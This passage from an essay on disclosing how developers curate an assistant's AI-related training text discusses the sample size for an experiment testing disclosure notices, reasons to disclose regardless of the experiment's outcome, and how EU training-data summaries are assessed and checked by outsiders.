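- show the notices to some extra participants who then use the assistant for something unrelated, such as a recipe, to see whether the notice alone changes their view of AI.

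The experiment would need thousands of participants. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, using the usual 5% two-sided test, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people. Detecting an effect of 0.175 standard deviations would take about 510 people per group, or 2,550 across all five groups. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 2,050 per group, or 10,250 in total.

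Ibrahim and colleagues found that explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morality about twice as much as they lowered people's belief that they themselves were in the right. An experiment just large enough to detect the first effect would usually miss the second, and researchers could then wrongly conclude that a notice reduced trust in the chatbot but not its influence.

Comparing each of the four notices with the group that saw none increases the risk of a false positive, and a standard correction for that raises the 510 to about 730. Taking people's first estimates into account would reduce the number needed, because they help predict the final ones. If the two had a correlation of 0.7, the number would fall by roughly half. Asking each person several questions would also reduce it, though comparing worried and unworried users would require more people.

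A follow-up a month later would show whether any effect lasted once users had got used to the notice.

### Reasons to disclose even if users don't correct

Even if the experiment found that none of the notices improved anyone's estimates, there would still be a case for disclosure, because people can have a legitimate interest in a fact that doesn't make them better judges. A vegetarian wants to know whether a sweet contains gelatine, even if it tastes the same. Some people may likewise not want to learn about AI from an assistant whose maker chose its training text on the subject, and they can't avoid it if nobody tells them. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, makes a similar argument in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of its brief supporting the California act. It argues that users should be able to decide "as both consumers and citizens".

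This argument supports a specific notice more strongly than a vague one such as "we curated the text", from which people learn hardly anything. It is also weaker if the notice misleads people, for instance by implying a slant that the developer has looked for and not found.

Experts can use details that most users can't. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed 242 checks for the EU summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, covering matters such as whether the information is complete and easy to find. In January 2026, they found only five summaries to assess. When Maynard last updated the collection of summaries in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, seven developers had published summaries covering eleven models. Anthropic has since done so too.

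Such work puts some pressure on developers. The AI Accountability Lab's assessment *Claude Opus 5* criticises Anthropic's summary for describing the data only at a high level and not listing the models that produced synthetic text. The lab's *GPT-5.5* gave an earlier OpenAI summary grades of C+ and D+. Few users will read these assessments, but a journalist or a company choosing an assistant for its staff might.

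Outsiders can also check a published statement. Johnston compared Anthropic's California disclosure with what was already public about the company's data, and pointed out that the disclosure didn't mention the printed books Anthropic had bought and scanned. Anthropic's later EU summary for Opus 5 does include "acquired physical texts", perhaps because the EU form asks about sources that don't fit its other categories.

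The EU summaries are still difficult to check. Maynard notes that no official register lists them, nobody audits them, and developers report on the form whether they used a source but not how much. The AI Office can demand corrections, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data. Regulators and researchers would learn far more from a sample of the added documents, the rules for removing text, and the results of a comparison between models trained on curated and uncurated text.

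Very little of that belongs in a chat window. A developer could publish the full details for researchers and regulators, and give users a short notice with a link. If the experiment showed that the notice made users less accurate, the developer could drop it and keep publishing the details, which would still be useful to experts.
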